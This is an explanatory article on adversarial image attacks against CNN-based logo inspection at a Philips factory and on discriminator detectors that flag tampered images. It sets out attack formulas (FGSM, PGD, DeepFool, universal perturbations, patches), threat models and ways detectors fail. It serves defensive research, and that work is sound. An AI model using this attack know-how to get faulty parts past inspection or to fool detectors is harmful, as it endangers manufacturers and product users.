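# Detecting adversarial images in industrial camera streams: discriminator-based detectors and their limits

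## How does a camera inspect products on a production line, and how could its images be altered?

In automated visual inspection, a camera photographs each part on a production line, and software decides from the image whether the part passes. Increasingly, that software is a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell good parts from bad ones. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a network give the wrong answer, even when the image looks much the same to a person. One proposed defence is a detector, a second system that checks each image and flags those that seem to have been tampered with. Many detectors rely on a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish clean images from attacked ones.

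Few factories have let researchers attack their inspection images and publish the results. The Philips plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, which makes shavers, baby bottles and soothers, is an exception. Its station for checking printed logos is a good example of how the parts of an inspection system work together.

### The logo station at Drachten

Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues (2022) describe the station in *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks*. After printing a logo on a product, the printer triggers the inspection system, and a camera takes a picture. Lamps and a light reflection box keep the lighting constant, so differences between images should come from the print. The picture goes to an industrial server, where a neural network (the inspection model, from here on) sorts it into one of three classes: good, double print or interrupted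 print. Good parts go on to assembly, and the line discards the rest.

A double print is a logo printed twice, with the copies overlapping. According to *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022), an interrupted print is missing small patches of ink and looks scratched.

The main reason to automate this inspection is to save time. *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (2021) describes operators at Drachten who spend several seconds handling, inspecting and labelling each product, and estimates that automation could speed up the process by more than 40%. Tired people also miss defects, and *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) points out that this risk grows as defects become rarer. It is not entirely clear how much of the inspection the factory had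 automated by 2022. Anastasiou and colleagues describe a system that Philips had deployed, while other papers from the same year still treat automatic inspection of the logos as a future step.

### How the inspection model reaches a verdict

The server processes each photograph as a grid of numbers. The logo images are greyscale and measure 220 by 360 pixels, so each contains 79,200 brightness values. Otsu's thresholding first finds the brightness level that best separates dark pixels from light ones, then sets each pixel to black or white so that the print stands out. Preprocessing then scales the values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

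The inspection model is a convolutional neural network, or CNN, which scans this grid with small filters. Each filter is a 3-by-3 square of numbers. The network places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the number over it, adds the nine products, then moves the filter along and repeats. One filter might produce large sums along the edge of a letter, another at thin gaps in the ink. The configuration for the logo images lists 16 filters. The network sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. A last layer combines the remaining values into one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.96 for good, 0.01 for double print and 0.03 for interrupted print, and the network chooses the class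 with the largest number.

The numbers in the filters start out random, and training adjusts them. The network classifies a batch of labelled images, in this case 200, and the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave the correct labels low probability. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the loss. It changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the next batch, going through the whole collection ten times.

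People label the images. *Synthetic Data Augmentation Using GAN For Improved Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) estimates that labeling a set of 3,518 Philips logo images takes close to eight person-hours, or roughly eight seconds an image. Anastasiou and colleagues used a similar set, with 2,700 good prints, 244 double prints and 620 interrupted ones. They consider it representative of the line over some period, but about one print in four is faulty, which suggests that someone gathered defects for the set. People supervise the model's training on a separate server and then copy the finished model to the industrial server.

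An attacker can use the same calculus to raise the loss, by keeping the network fixed and calculating which way to change each pixel. These changes form a perturbation, which is added to the clean image pixel by pixel. The attacker replaces the image *x* with *x* + *δ*, where no entry of *δ* is larger than a limit *ε*, called the perturbation budget, and the model's prediction for *x* + *δ* is wrong. An image that someone has deliberately altered to cause a wrong prediction is called an adversarial image. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it similarly, as a sample that is similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants.

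A change too faint to see can alter the verdict because its effects add up across many pixels. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the score for "good" were just a weighted sum of the 79,200 pixels, with weights that average 0.001 in size. Changing one pixel by 0.01, less than three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image, would move the score by about 0.00001. Changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the score, would raise it by 79,200 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.79, which could easily change the verdict. Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but they behave enough like them when the changes are small for the same method to work.

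Researchers usually want the perturbation to be invisible, but this matters less on an automated production line because most of the time nobody is looking at the images.

### Where the image could change

Between the printer and the verdict there are five places to interfere.

- Someone could alter the part itself, for instance with a mark or a sticker, much as researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.
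- Someone could tamper with the lamps or the reflection box, so that glare hides a gap in the print or a shadow imitates one.
- Someone could break into the camera and change the picture at the moment of capture.
- Someone with access to the network link could edit or swap the picture on its way to the server.
- Malicious software on the server could change the image just before the inspection model reads it.

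A change made earlier has to survive more variation and processing. A mark on the part must still work after small shifts in position and lighting, and then after preprocessing. Otsu's thresholding, for example, would remove a faint grey perturbation except in pixels already near the threshold. Software on the server can alter the image after preprocessing, which is when Anastasiou and colleagues added their perturbations.

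In their threat model, the attacker can reach the camera, the industrial server or the training server. This assumes broad access, and an attacker who controls the industrial server doesn't need an adversarial image, since they could overwrite "interrupted print" with "good". Adversarial images make most sense for an attacker who can alter the camera's picture but not the classification result, or who wants the server's software and records to look normal afterwards.

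An attacker with access to the training server can instead poison the model by corrupting the examples it learns from, without altering the live images. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) found that false labels in less than 12% of the training data could seriously distort a steel-inspection model's estimates of how large and how critical a defect was. A detector that checks incoming images for perturbations is not designed to detect poisoned training data.

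### What an attacker could gain

To get faulty parts shipped, an attacker has to make the inspection system label a "double print" or "interrupted print" as "good". Swapping one defect label for the other wouldn't help, because the line discards the part either way. NIST calls this a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. A misprinted logo mostly hurts the brand, but the Drachten factory also makes a decorative shaver part that sits against or very near the skin. Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Beats Machine* that defects in this part could affect the shaver's performance and even its safety.

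Getting good parts scrapped is easier, since either defect label leads to rejection. This wastes material and machine time, and if rejects pile up fast enough, someone will presumably stop the line to look for a printer fault that does not exist. False AI alarms can cause unnecessary downtime even without an attacker. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists this among the risks of using AI in industrial systems.

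CORDIS's *People-first approach helps build trust in manufacturing AI* describes a pilot at the Philips factory in which the system consulted a human when it was uncertain. An attacker could target such a system more subtly by making it uncertain often enough to overload staff with manual checks. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE (2026), includes a general version of this tactic, in which an attacker floods a system with junk data so that analysts waste time on it.

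### What the attacker knows

Computing a perturbation as described above requires the gradient, which in turn requires access to the model. NIST calls this the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Researchers make this strong assumption largely to test the worst case, but it could hold at Drachten. The model is a file on the industrial server, so an intruder who reaches the server can copy it and compute perturbations elsewhere, unobserved.

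In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can submit images and see the output. If the model returns class probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker has to find the boundary between two labels by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few for an online service. On a production line, the attacker may see only whether a part is accepted or rejected, and several hundred strange images of the same shaver would be much harder to hide.

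The attacker can avoid most of those queries by training a substitute model on similar images. They have full access to this model, so they can use it to compute perturbations and then apply them against the real target. This often works because different networks trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. MITRE notes that the substitute has to be close enough to the target.

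Many realistic attackers have partial knowledge of a model, which NIST calls the gray-box range. For example, they may know its architecture but not its trained weights. Published research helps them. MITRE warns that attackers can search for papers by a company's employees to learn which models it uses. Anastasiou and colleagues, including a co-author at Philips, published the image size, filter size and training settings of a model they chose to match the one at the factory. Publishing such details is normal scientific practice, and others need them to check the results, but they also give useful information to an attacker interested in this line.

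### Where the detector sits

Rožanec and colleagues propose a two-layer system. The first layer is a detector that checks whether someone has tampered with the image, and the second is the ordinary inspection model. An image must pass the detector's check before anyone acts on the inspection model's result.

The detector gives each image a suspicion score and compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the factory accepts the inspection verdict and passes or scraps the part as usual. If the score is above it, the factory has to decide what to do with the part, because a suspicious image may show a perfect logo or a ruined one. A second photograph would help against a one-off glitch but not against a hacked camera. Sending the part to a person is safer, and a line where people already check uncertain cases could send them the flagged parts too.

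Anastasiou and colleagues instead use a discriminator that learns the product classes and the attack together. For the logo images, it has six possible outputs (good, attacked good, double print, attacked double print and so on), and it works as a post-processing module that raises alerts. In either arrangement, the detector needs to receive the same pixels as the inspection model. If it checks the image as it leaves the camera and the attacker changes the image later on the server, the detector will pass the clean image and the inspection model will classify the altered one.

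### Has anyone done this to a real factory?

There is no known public account of an attacker using adversarial images against a working factory's inspection line. In research, Anastasiou and colleagues attacked real production images, but on a test set-up rather than the running line. The EU project STAR, which ran the Philips pilot, also used an experimental testbed for its work on attacks, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. A conference abstract in IMECE's *Securing Advanced Manufacturing* describes a similar exercise with images of threaded fasteners.

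It is hard to judge how reassuring this is. From the outside, a successful attack on an inspection model looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, so it might never be identified unless the factory keeps its images and someone re-examines them. Companies also have little reason to publicise an attack. On the other hand, a saboteur with access to a factory network has simpler targets.

Real attacks on image-based systems have occurred in other fields. According to a MITRE fact sheet, an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system caused losses of over $77 million. In a study that NIST describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients.

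The ATLAS catalogue supports this. It rates manual modification of inputs as "Realized", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as used by an attacker in a real incident. It rates optimised attacks, whether white-box, black-box or through a substitute model, only as "Demonstrated", which covers exercises and demonstrations on realistic systems. Researchers have tested detectors on Philips images mostly against optimised attacks.

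## Which attacks are the detectors built to catch?

Researchers train and test most detectors on a few well-known attacks. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes an early detector built at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and tested against three methods, all of which spread faint noise over the whole image. The range of attacks has grown since then, and *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) also covers patches, rotations and texture changes. Each kind of attack leaves a different trace in the image, and some traces are much easier to detect than others.

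These are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the images the inspection model receives in use and leaves the model itself unchanged. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the training data. One type is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular mark appears in the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes backdoors planted during training from adversarial attacks on the finished model. A detector also learns from examples, so its own training images need protection from poisoning.

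### How invisible changes add up

In the earlier weighted-sum example, small changes to many pixels added up to a large change in the score. Whether such a change flips the verdict depends on the margin, which is the distance between the original score and the pass threshold. Suppose the same kind of model takes a greyscale image of 400 by 400 pixels, or 160,000 in all, and passes a part if the sum is above zero. Each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. A faulty part scores −1, so the attacker must raise the score by more than 1 to get it passed.

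The attacker adds 2/255 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 2/255 from each pixel with a negative weight. This change of two grey levels is too small for a person to notice. The score rises by 160,000 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 1.25, and the faulty part passes with a score of 0.25.

Random noise of the same strength, with each pixel equally likely to go up or down, would typically move the score by only about 0.003, some four hundred times less, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks show a similar contrast. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. An adversarial perturbation may look like noise, but it follows the model's weights, which gives a detector a pattern to learn.

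The weighted-sum argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Metzen and colleagues report that Tanay and Griffin objected that a larger image also produces a larger clean score, so the perturbation's effect doesn't automatically grow relative to that score. There is also experimental evidence against the explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region they act exactly like a weighted sum. If the linear explanation were right, a clean image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random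 direction. The example is still a fair guide to how small changes accumulate, but it probably isn't the full reason why networks fail.

### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the clean image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's trained weights and *L* the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ *L* shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every pixel then changes by *ε*, the maximum allowed. To push the model towards labelling a faulty part "good", the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

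The trace is crude because almost every pixel ends up exactly *ε* lighter or darker than before, except those that were already near black or white. A detector can learn what this kind of texture looks like on top of a normal image, even though it never receives the clean original and so can't subtract that from the image it is given.

FGSM calculates the gradient once and trusts it for the whole distance. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same, usually from a random starting point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. Each step is:

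*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The step size *α* is smaller than *ε*. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than *ε* from its original value, and in practice also keeps every pixel between black and white.

Kurakin and colleagues found that iterated attacks fooled a network more often than FGSM, with finer changes that left the picture intact. They tested the attacks on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the network's accuracy with a budget of only 2/255, but hardly improved until the budget passed 32/255. Accuracy came close to zero at 128/255, but by then the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people too.

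PGD perturbations are also more varied. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same, but the perturbations differed widely. A detector therefore has to learn what many different perturbations share, rather than memorise one noise pattern for each product.

### The perturbation budget

The budget *ε* limits how much any single pixel may change, but not how many pixels change. Researchers call the largest change to any pixel the L∞ distance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe two common alternatives: L2, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, and L0, the number of pixels that differ. They caution that none of the three perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

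Papers also express *ε* on different scales, so it is easy to misread. Some give it as a fraction of the range from black to white, and others use a scale of 0 to 255. An *ε* of 8 on the second scale is the same budget as 0.031 on the first.

A change of 8/255 is hard to see. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to 16/255 or less, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) is a little stricter, and describes a change of about 4%, or 10/255, as often slightly perceivable. Visibility surely depends on the picture, and a smooth plastic surface probably hides noise less well than a photograph of a forest. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one grey level, which is too small to see.

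An *ε* of 0.3 is about 76 grey levels, and anyone would notice it. White plastic turns light grey in places and black ink turns dark grey. Values this large are still common in research on images that are almost purely black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and argued that this was reasonable because each pixel is essentially "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digit. The same argument could apply to a thresholded image of a printed logo. An attack this large is a fair test of the inspection model, but we can't learn much from it about faint attacks.

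Metzen and colleagues tested attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Larger budgets generally fooled the classifier more often but also made the attack easier to detect. People could not see the changes at any of these budgets. On an even mix of clean and attacked images, where guessing would be right half the time, the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time against attacks that pushed it below 10%.

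Detectors trained on attacks with large perturbation budgets did poorly on attacks with small ones, while those trained on small budgets did reasonably well on large ones. A high detection rate at a budget of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work at 8/255. Any detection rate, including those that Anastasiou and colleagues report for the Philips logos, needs to be read together with its budget.

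### The smallest change that works

FGSM changes each pixel by the full budget, even when a smaller change would flip the label. Minimal-change attacks search for the smallest perturbation that flips it. In the weighted-sum example, the attacker needed to raise the score by 1 point, and changing each pixel by 1.6 grey levels would be just enough. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 would change each pixel by eight levels and raise the score by 5 points.

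DeepFool applies this idea to real networks. It treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the shortest step to the nearest boundary between two labels, and takes it. Because the network isn't actually linear, the image may not have crossed the boundary, so the method recalculates and steps again until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that its perturbations were on average about five times smaller than those of FGSM. The gap was wider on ImageNet. With one network, GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length (in L2 distance), against 4.7% for an FGSM attack just strong enough to fool the network on 90% of images. DeepFool took about ten times as long as FGSM, but still under a second per image.

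Carlini and Wagner's attacks use optimisation to pursue two goals, a small distance from the original image and a wrong label. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the L2 version balances these goals with a binary search and finds smaller perturbations than earlier attacks. The attacks became well known because they succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The L0 version leaves a different trace because it changes as few pixels as possible but may change them heavily.

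The detectors are built to catch attacks that use the faintest perturbations. Metzen and colleagues rated FGSM as weak, DeepFool as relatively strong and the iterated attacks as in between, considering how often each attack fooled the classifier and how hard it was to detect.

A faint trace can be hard to learn from. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, one detector did no better than guessing against an iterated L2 attack at the smallest budget tested. Another detector, trained on the same attack at three times that budget, was right 78% of the time on the faint version, which goes against the usual pattern. The faint attack evidently left a detectable trace, which suggests that the first detector failed because its training went wrong.

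### Attacks without a gradient for every image

Square Attack needs only the model's scores. It first lays vertical stripes, one pixel wide, over the image, each lighter or darker by *ε*. It then shifts the brightness of a randomly placed square, submits the result to the model and keeps the change if the scores move towards a mistake. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report in *Square Attack* that it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best comparable attack. It also beat some attacks that had full access to the model, partly because defences that obscure the gradient have no effect on it.

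Like FGSM, the method changes nearly every pixel by the full *ε*. But the pattern consists of stripes and blocks, so a detector that has only learned fine-grained noise may miss it.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most images. To build one, the attacker goes through a set of sample images, adds the smallest extra change needed to fool the model on each, and trims the pattern whenever it exceeds a size limit. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used patterns with a limit of 10/255 to change the predicted label of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet images, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet more than 30% of the time.

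Using one fixed pattern would suit a hacked factory camera well, because the camera only has to add it to every frame, with no calculation while the line is running. But the repetition could also expose the attack. If every part sits in the same position, averaging a few hundred frames and comparing the result with an older average could reveal the pattern, even if no single frame looks suspicious. The attacker could respond by switching between patterns, since the same study produced several that barely resembled one another.

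### Changes that a pixel budget does not describe

Shifting a photograph slightly can change many of its pixels a great deal, even though it looks the same to a person. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. The worst combination for each picture reduced accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. These attacks add no noise for a detector to find, although a rotation can leave empty corners.

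On a line with a fixed camera, a simple alignment check would easily catch a logo tilted by 30 degrees. A tilt of two or three degrees is harder to catch, because parts presumably get nudged out of place all the time. Engstrom and colleagues found that even small random movements could cut accuracy by up to 30%, so some misclassifications will happen without any attacker.

Unlike faint noise, an adversarial patch is obvious to anyone who looks at the image. The attacker replaces one small area and leaves the rest untouched. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a patch to work at many positions, sizes and angles, then printed it as a sticker. A network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but with the sticker beside the banana, it classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list dozens of physical attacks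 on vision systems, many of them patches and others made with stickers, clothing or projected light.

Attacks on colour change every pixel according to one rule. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, searched for a function that maps each colour to a slightly different one, so that all pixels of the same red become the same lighter red. This preserves edges and shading, so the changes can be larger than with separate noise on each pixel. The colour change alone reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a simpler rule, shifting the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amount. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) also borrows texture from other pictures, producing natural-looking images that differ greatly from the original by any pixel measure.

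Greyscale images have no hue to shift, but an attacker can still remap their brightness, and the result may look just like an image taken under an ageing lamp. The Philips logo station is partly protected because its thresholding step adapts to each image. If an attacker dimmed the whole image evenly before that step, the black and white version would be almost the same.

Boughdiri and colleagues tested their detector on five of these families using Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They report the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.961 for FGSM, 0.942 for PGD, 0.910 for patches, 0.894 for functional attacks (changes to things like texture and material) and 0.883 for rotations and other geometric changes. The score for geometric changes may be lowest because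 part of the detector shifts and warps each image slightly to check whether the prediction changes. It treats these movements as harmless, but geometric attacks use the same kind of movement.

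## How does a discriminator trained on attacked images work?

The most direct way to build a discriminator is to train a network to tell clean images from attacked ones, using labeled examples of both. A factory is unlikely to have recordings of real attacks, but with a copy of the inspection model it can make as many attacked images as it needs by running FGSM, DeepFool or another known attack on ordinary product photographs.

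### The training steps

Metzen and colleagues first train the inspection model (in their case, a general image classifier) on clean images. They then run an attack on each training image to make one attacked copy of it. They label the originals 0 and the copies 1. Finally, they freeze the inspection model's weights and train the discriminator on the originals and copies together.

For the Philips logos, this would mean 3,564 originals and 3,564 copies. Nobody has to add the new labels by hand, because the program that makes the copies can record which images it altered. Making the copies takes longer with attacks that work in many steps, such as PGD.

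The discriminator turns each image *x* into a number *p*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which should be low for clean images and high for attacked ones. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/2*n*) Σᵢ [log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ)) + log *p*(*x*ᵢ′)]

Here *n* is the number of originals, *x*ᵢ is an original and *x*ᵢ′ is its attacked copy. An attacked image adds 0.11 to the sum if the discriminator gives it a *p* of 0.9, and 2.30 if the discriminator gives it a *p* of 0.1. Because confident mistakes add the most to the sum, they have the most influence on training.

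Metzen and colleagues interpret *p* as the probability that an image is adversarial. This makes sense for their training data, where half the images are attacked. On a production line, where attacks are presumably very rare, *p* is better treated as a suspicion score to compare with a threshold.

Freezing the inspection model's weights ensures that adding the discriminator doesn't change the model's outputs. It also keeps the attacked copies useful, because they exploit those specific weights and might stop causing errors if the weights kept changing.

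The clean training data matters too. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a discriminator trained on clean and attacked simulations of particle collisions. At strict thresholds, it accepted as clean only about 80% of real, unattacked collisions from the CMS experiment at CERN. A factory discriminator could raise similar false alarms if its clean training images came from a different camera or an older version of the product.

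### Why a faint perturbation is learnable

A network can learn to spot a change that people can't see, partly because small effects across many pixels add up for the detector, just as they do for the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neighbouring pixels in a clean logo image differ by 3 grey levels on average, with a typical variation of about 3 levels. Over 79,200 pixels, the random error in that average is only about 0.01 levels. An attack that raised the average difference by half a level would be invisible to a person, but the increase would be more than forty times the random error. The true margin is much smaller because real images also differ from each other for ordinary reasons, though a fixed camera and constant lighting reduce those differences.

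The thresholded logo images may be an extreme case. If thresholding leaves only pure black and pure white, any grey pixel added afterwards reveals the tampering, and a simple check could find it without machine learning.

The discriminator has to learn something about the direction of an attack, because a count of pixel differences would also flag harmless camera noise. Metzen and colleagues explain how this could work using an idea from Tanay and Griffin. Realistic product images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and we can picture them as a thin sheet in a much larger space. In a trained network, the boundary between "good" and "interrupted print" may run very close and almost parallel to the sheet, rather than cutting straight across it as it ideally would, so a tiny step off the sheet is enough to change the classification. The discriminator then needs to recognise images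 that lie slightly off the sheet, towards a nearby boundary. It isn't given the locations of the boundaries, but learns which directions matter from the attacked copies.

This only works if an attack perturbs images in consistent directions, which it might not, since even universal perturbations for the same network can look quite different from one another. Metzen and colleagues take their detection results as evidence that the attacks they tested are regular enough to learn. They also suggest that adding randomness to future attacks could make them harder to detect.

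Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) make a more general argument in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. If attacked images followed the same distribution as the training images, the model would classify them correctly. It doesn't, so the distributions must differ, and a large enough sample should reveal the difference. In their tests on handwritten digits, a statistical test needed only 50 FGSM images to detect it, although the perturbations were large, with a budget of 0.275. However, an inspection line has to judge parts one at a time, and the argument, which applies to groups of images, doesn't guarantee that any single attacked image looks unusual.

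### A separate network that reads the pixels

The simplest discriminator is a second network that shares only its input image with the inspection model. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, tested this design on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 83% to 15%. The second network recognised at least 99% of both the clean and the attacked images on all three benchmarks.

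These results did not hold for weaker attacks. Gong and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.03, or about eight grey levels. It caught 99.97% of attacks at that budget and all of the stronger ones, but only 0.3% at a budget of 0.01. They report that detection was always either nearly perfect or nearly zero. The abrupt drop suggests that the network had learned to recognise FGSM's uniform texture only above a certain strength.

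A separate network does not need the inspection model's internal values, so a factory could run it on another server or use it alongside a vendor's closed model. *FeatureLens* (2025) simplifies the design by reducing each image to 51 measured features and passing them to a small conventional classifier. Using so few features should make it easier to work out why an image triggered an alarm.

### A subnetwork that reads the internal layers

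Metzen and colleagues introduced a discriminator that branches off from the inspection model. Each layer of the model produces a grid of intermediate values as it processes an image, and the discriminator, a small subnetwork, takes the grid from one layer as its input. This reuses calculations the model already does. It may also make the trace of an attack clearer, because an attack can only change the model's verdict by changing the values in the later layers.

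Their main test used a 32-layer residual network, a CNN with shortcuts that carry values past groups of layers. It classified 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They trained the subnetwork on 45,000 images and their attacked copies, and used another 5,000 to choose the best version.

The subnetwork detected FGSM and the iterated attacks best when attached to a middle layer, where the network has already picked out fairly abstract features but hasn't yet shrunk the feature grid. The subnetwork therefore still gets fine spatial detail. It detected DeepFool best when attached to a later layer, possibly because DeepFool's changes are so small that they only stand out after several layers have amplified them, but the experiment didn't test this.

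To test the design on larger images, Metzen and colleagues attached the subnetwork to VGG16, an older and simpler type of CNN, and used images from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They then tested each detector on attacks it had not been trained on. The table shows each detector's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50. The L2 version of BIM (the basic iterative method) changes influential pixels more than others instead of changing them all by equal steps.

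| Trained on | FGSM | BIM (L∞) | BIM (L2) | DeepFool (L2) | DeepFool (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| BIM (L∞) | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| BIM (L2) | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

The test set had only 500 originals, so differences of one or two points mean little, but some gaps were much larger. A detector trained on FGSM was right 89% of the time on FGSM but only 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool. The detectors trained on DeepFool did well against every attack tested, so it is probably best to train on the strongest attack available.

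The CIFAR-10 results contradict that advice, because detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, while those trained on BIM did reasonably well on DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on either version of BIM also worked well on the other, but this was not the case on ImageNet. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. This is a fair summary of the ImageNet table, but a factory would still have to test its own combination of images and network.

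The scores include every attacked copy, even those that failed to fool the classifier. The detectors therefore learned to recognise attacked images whether or not the classifier got them wrong. This suits a factory, where a failed attack is still evidence of an intruder. None of these attackers tried to evade the detector, however. An attacker who targeted both the classifier and the detector could reduce the detector's accuracy to near chance.

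### When the factory replaces its inspection model

A subnetwork depends on the internal values of one particular model. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measured the effect of changing that model. Its detector also uses a frozen classifier and labels of 0 and 1, but it combines values from four stages of the network. The paper tested it with attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector.

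Without retraining, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.299 on a new classifier. This is worse than guessing, because the detector tended to rate clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. The test was somewhat unfair to the detector, since some of its connections to the new classifier had random weights. A detector trained from scratch on the new classifier reached 0.840, and one that kept part of the old detector and adapted the rest reached 0.877. The adapted detector needs the old classifier to run alongside the new one, and it did worse than the detector trained from scratch when only 1% of the training data was available. A factory that retrains its inspection model for each new product should therefore expect to retrain this kind of detector too.

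Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, also reuse a frozen network and train only a new output layer. They give no detection rates for individual attacks, and the validation accuracy of one version jumps between 70% and 100% from one training pass to the next. Their study shows that the design is still in use but gives little evidence of how well it works.

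### One network that names the product and the attack

The discriminator can also classify the product. Grosse and colleagues add one extra class to an ordinary classifier and train it to assign all attacked images to that class. On MNIST, the classifier caught over 99% of FGSM attacks at budgets of 0.2 and above, and 84% of attacks that change a few pixels heavily. Because they retrained the whole classifier, its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

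Anastasiou and colleagues go further and pair every product class with a second class for attacked images. With *N* product classes, the discriminator has 2*N* outputs, so the logo version has six. The attacked labels refer to the product's true condition, not to the prediction the attacker wanted.

The six outputs add up to 1. For one image, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

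| | Good | Double print | Interrupted print | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Attacked | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

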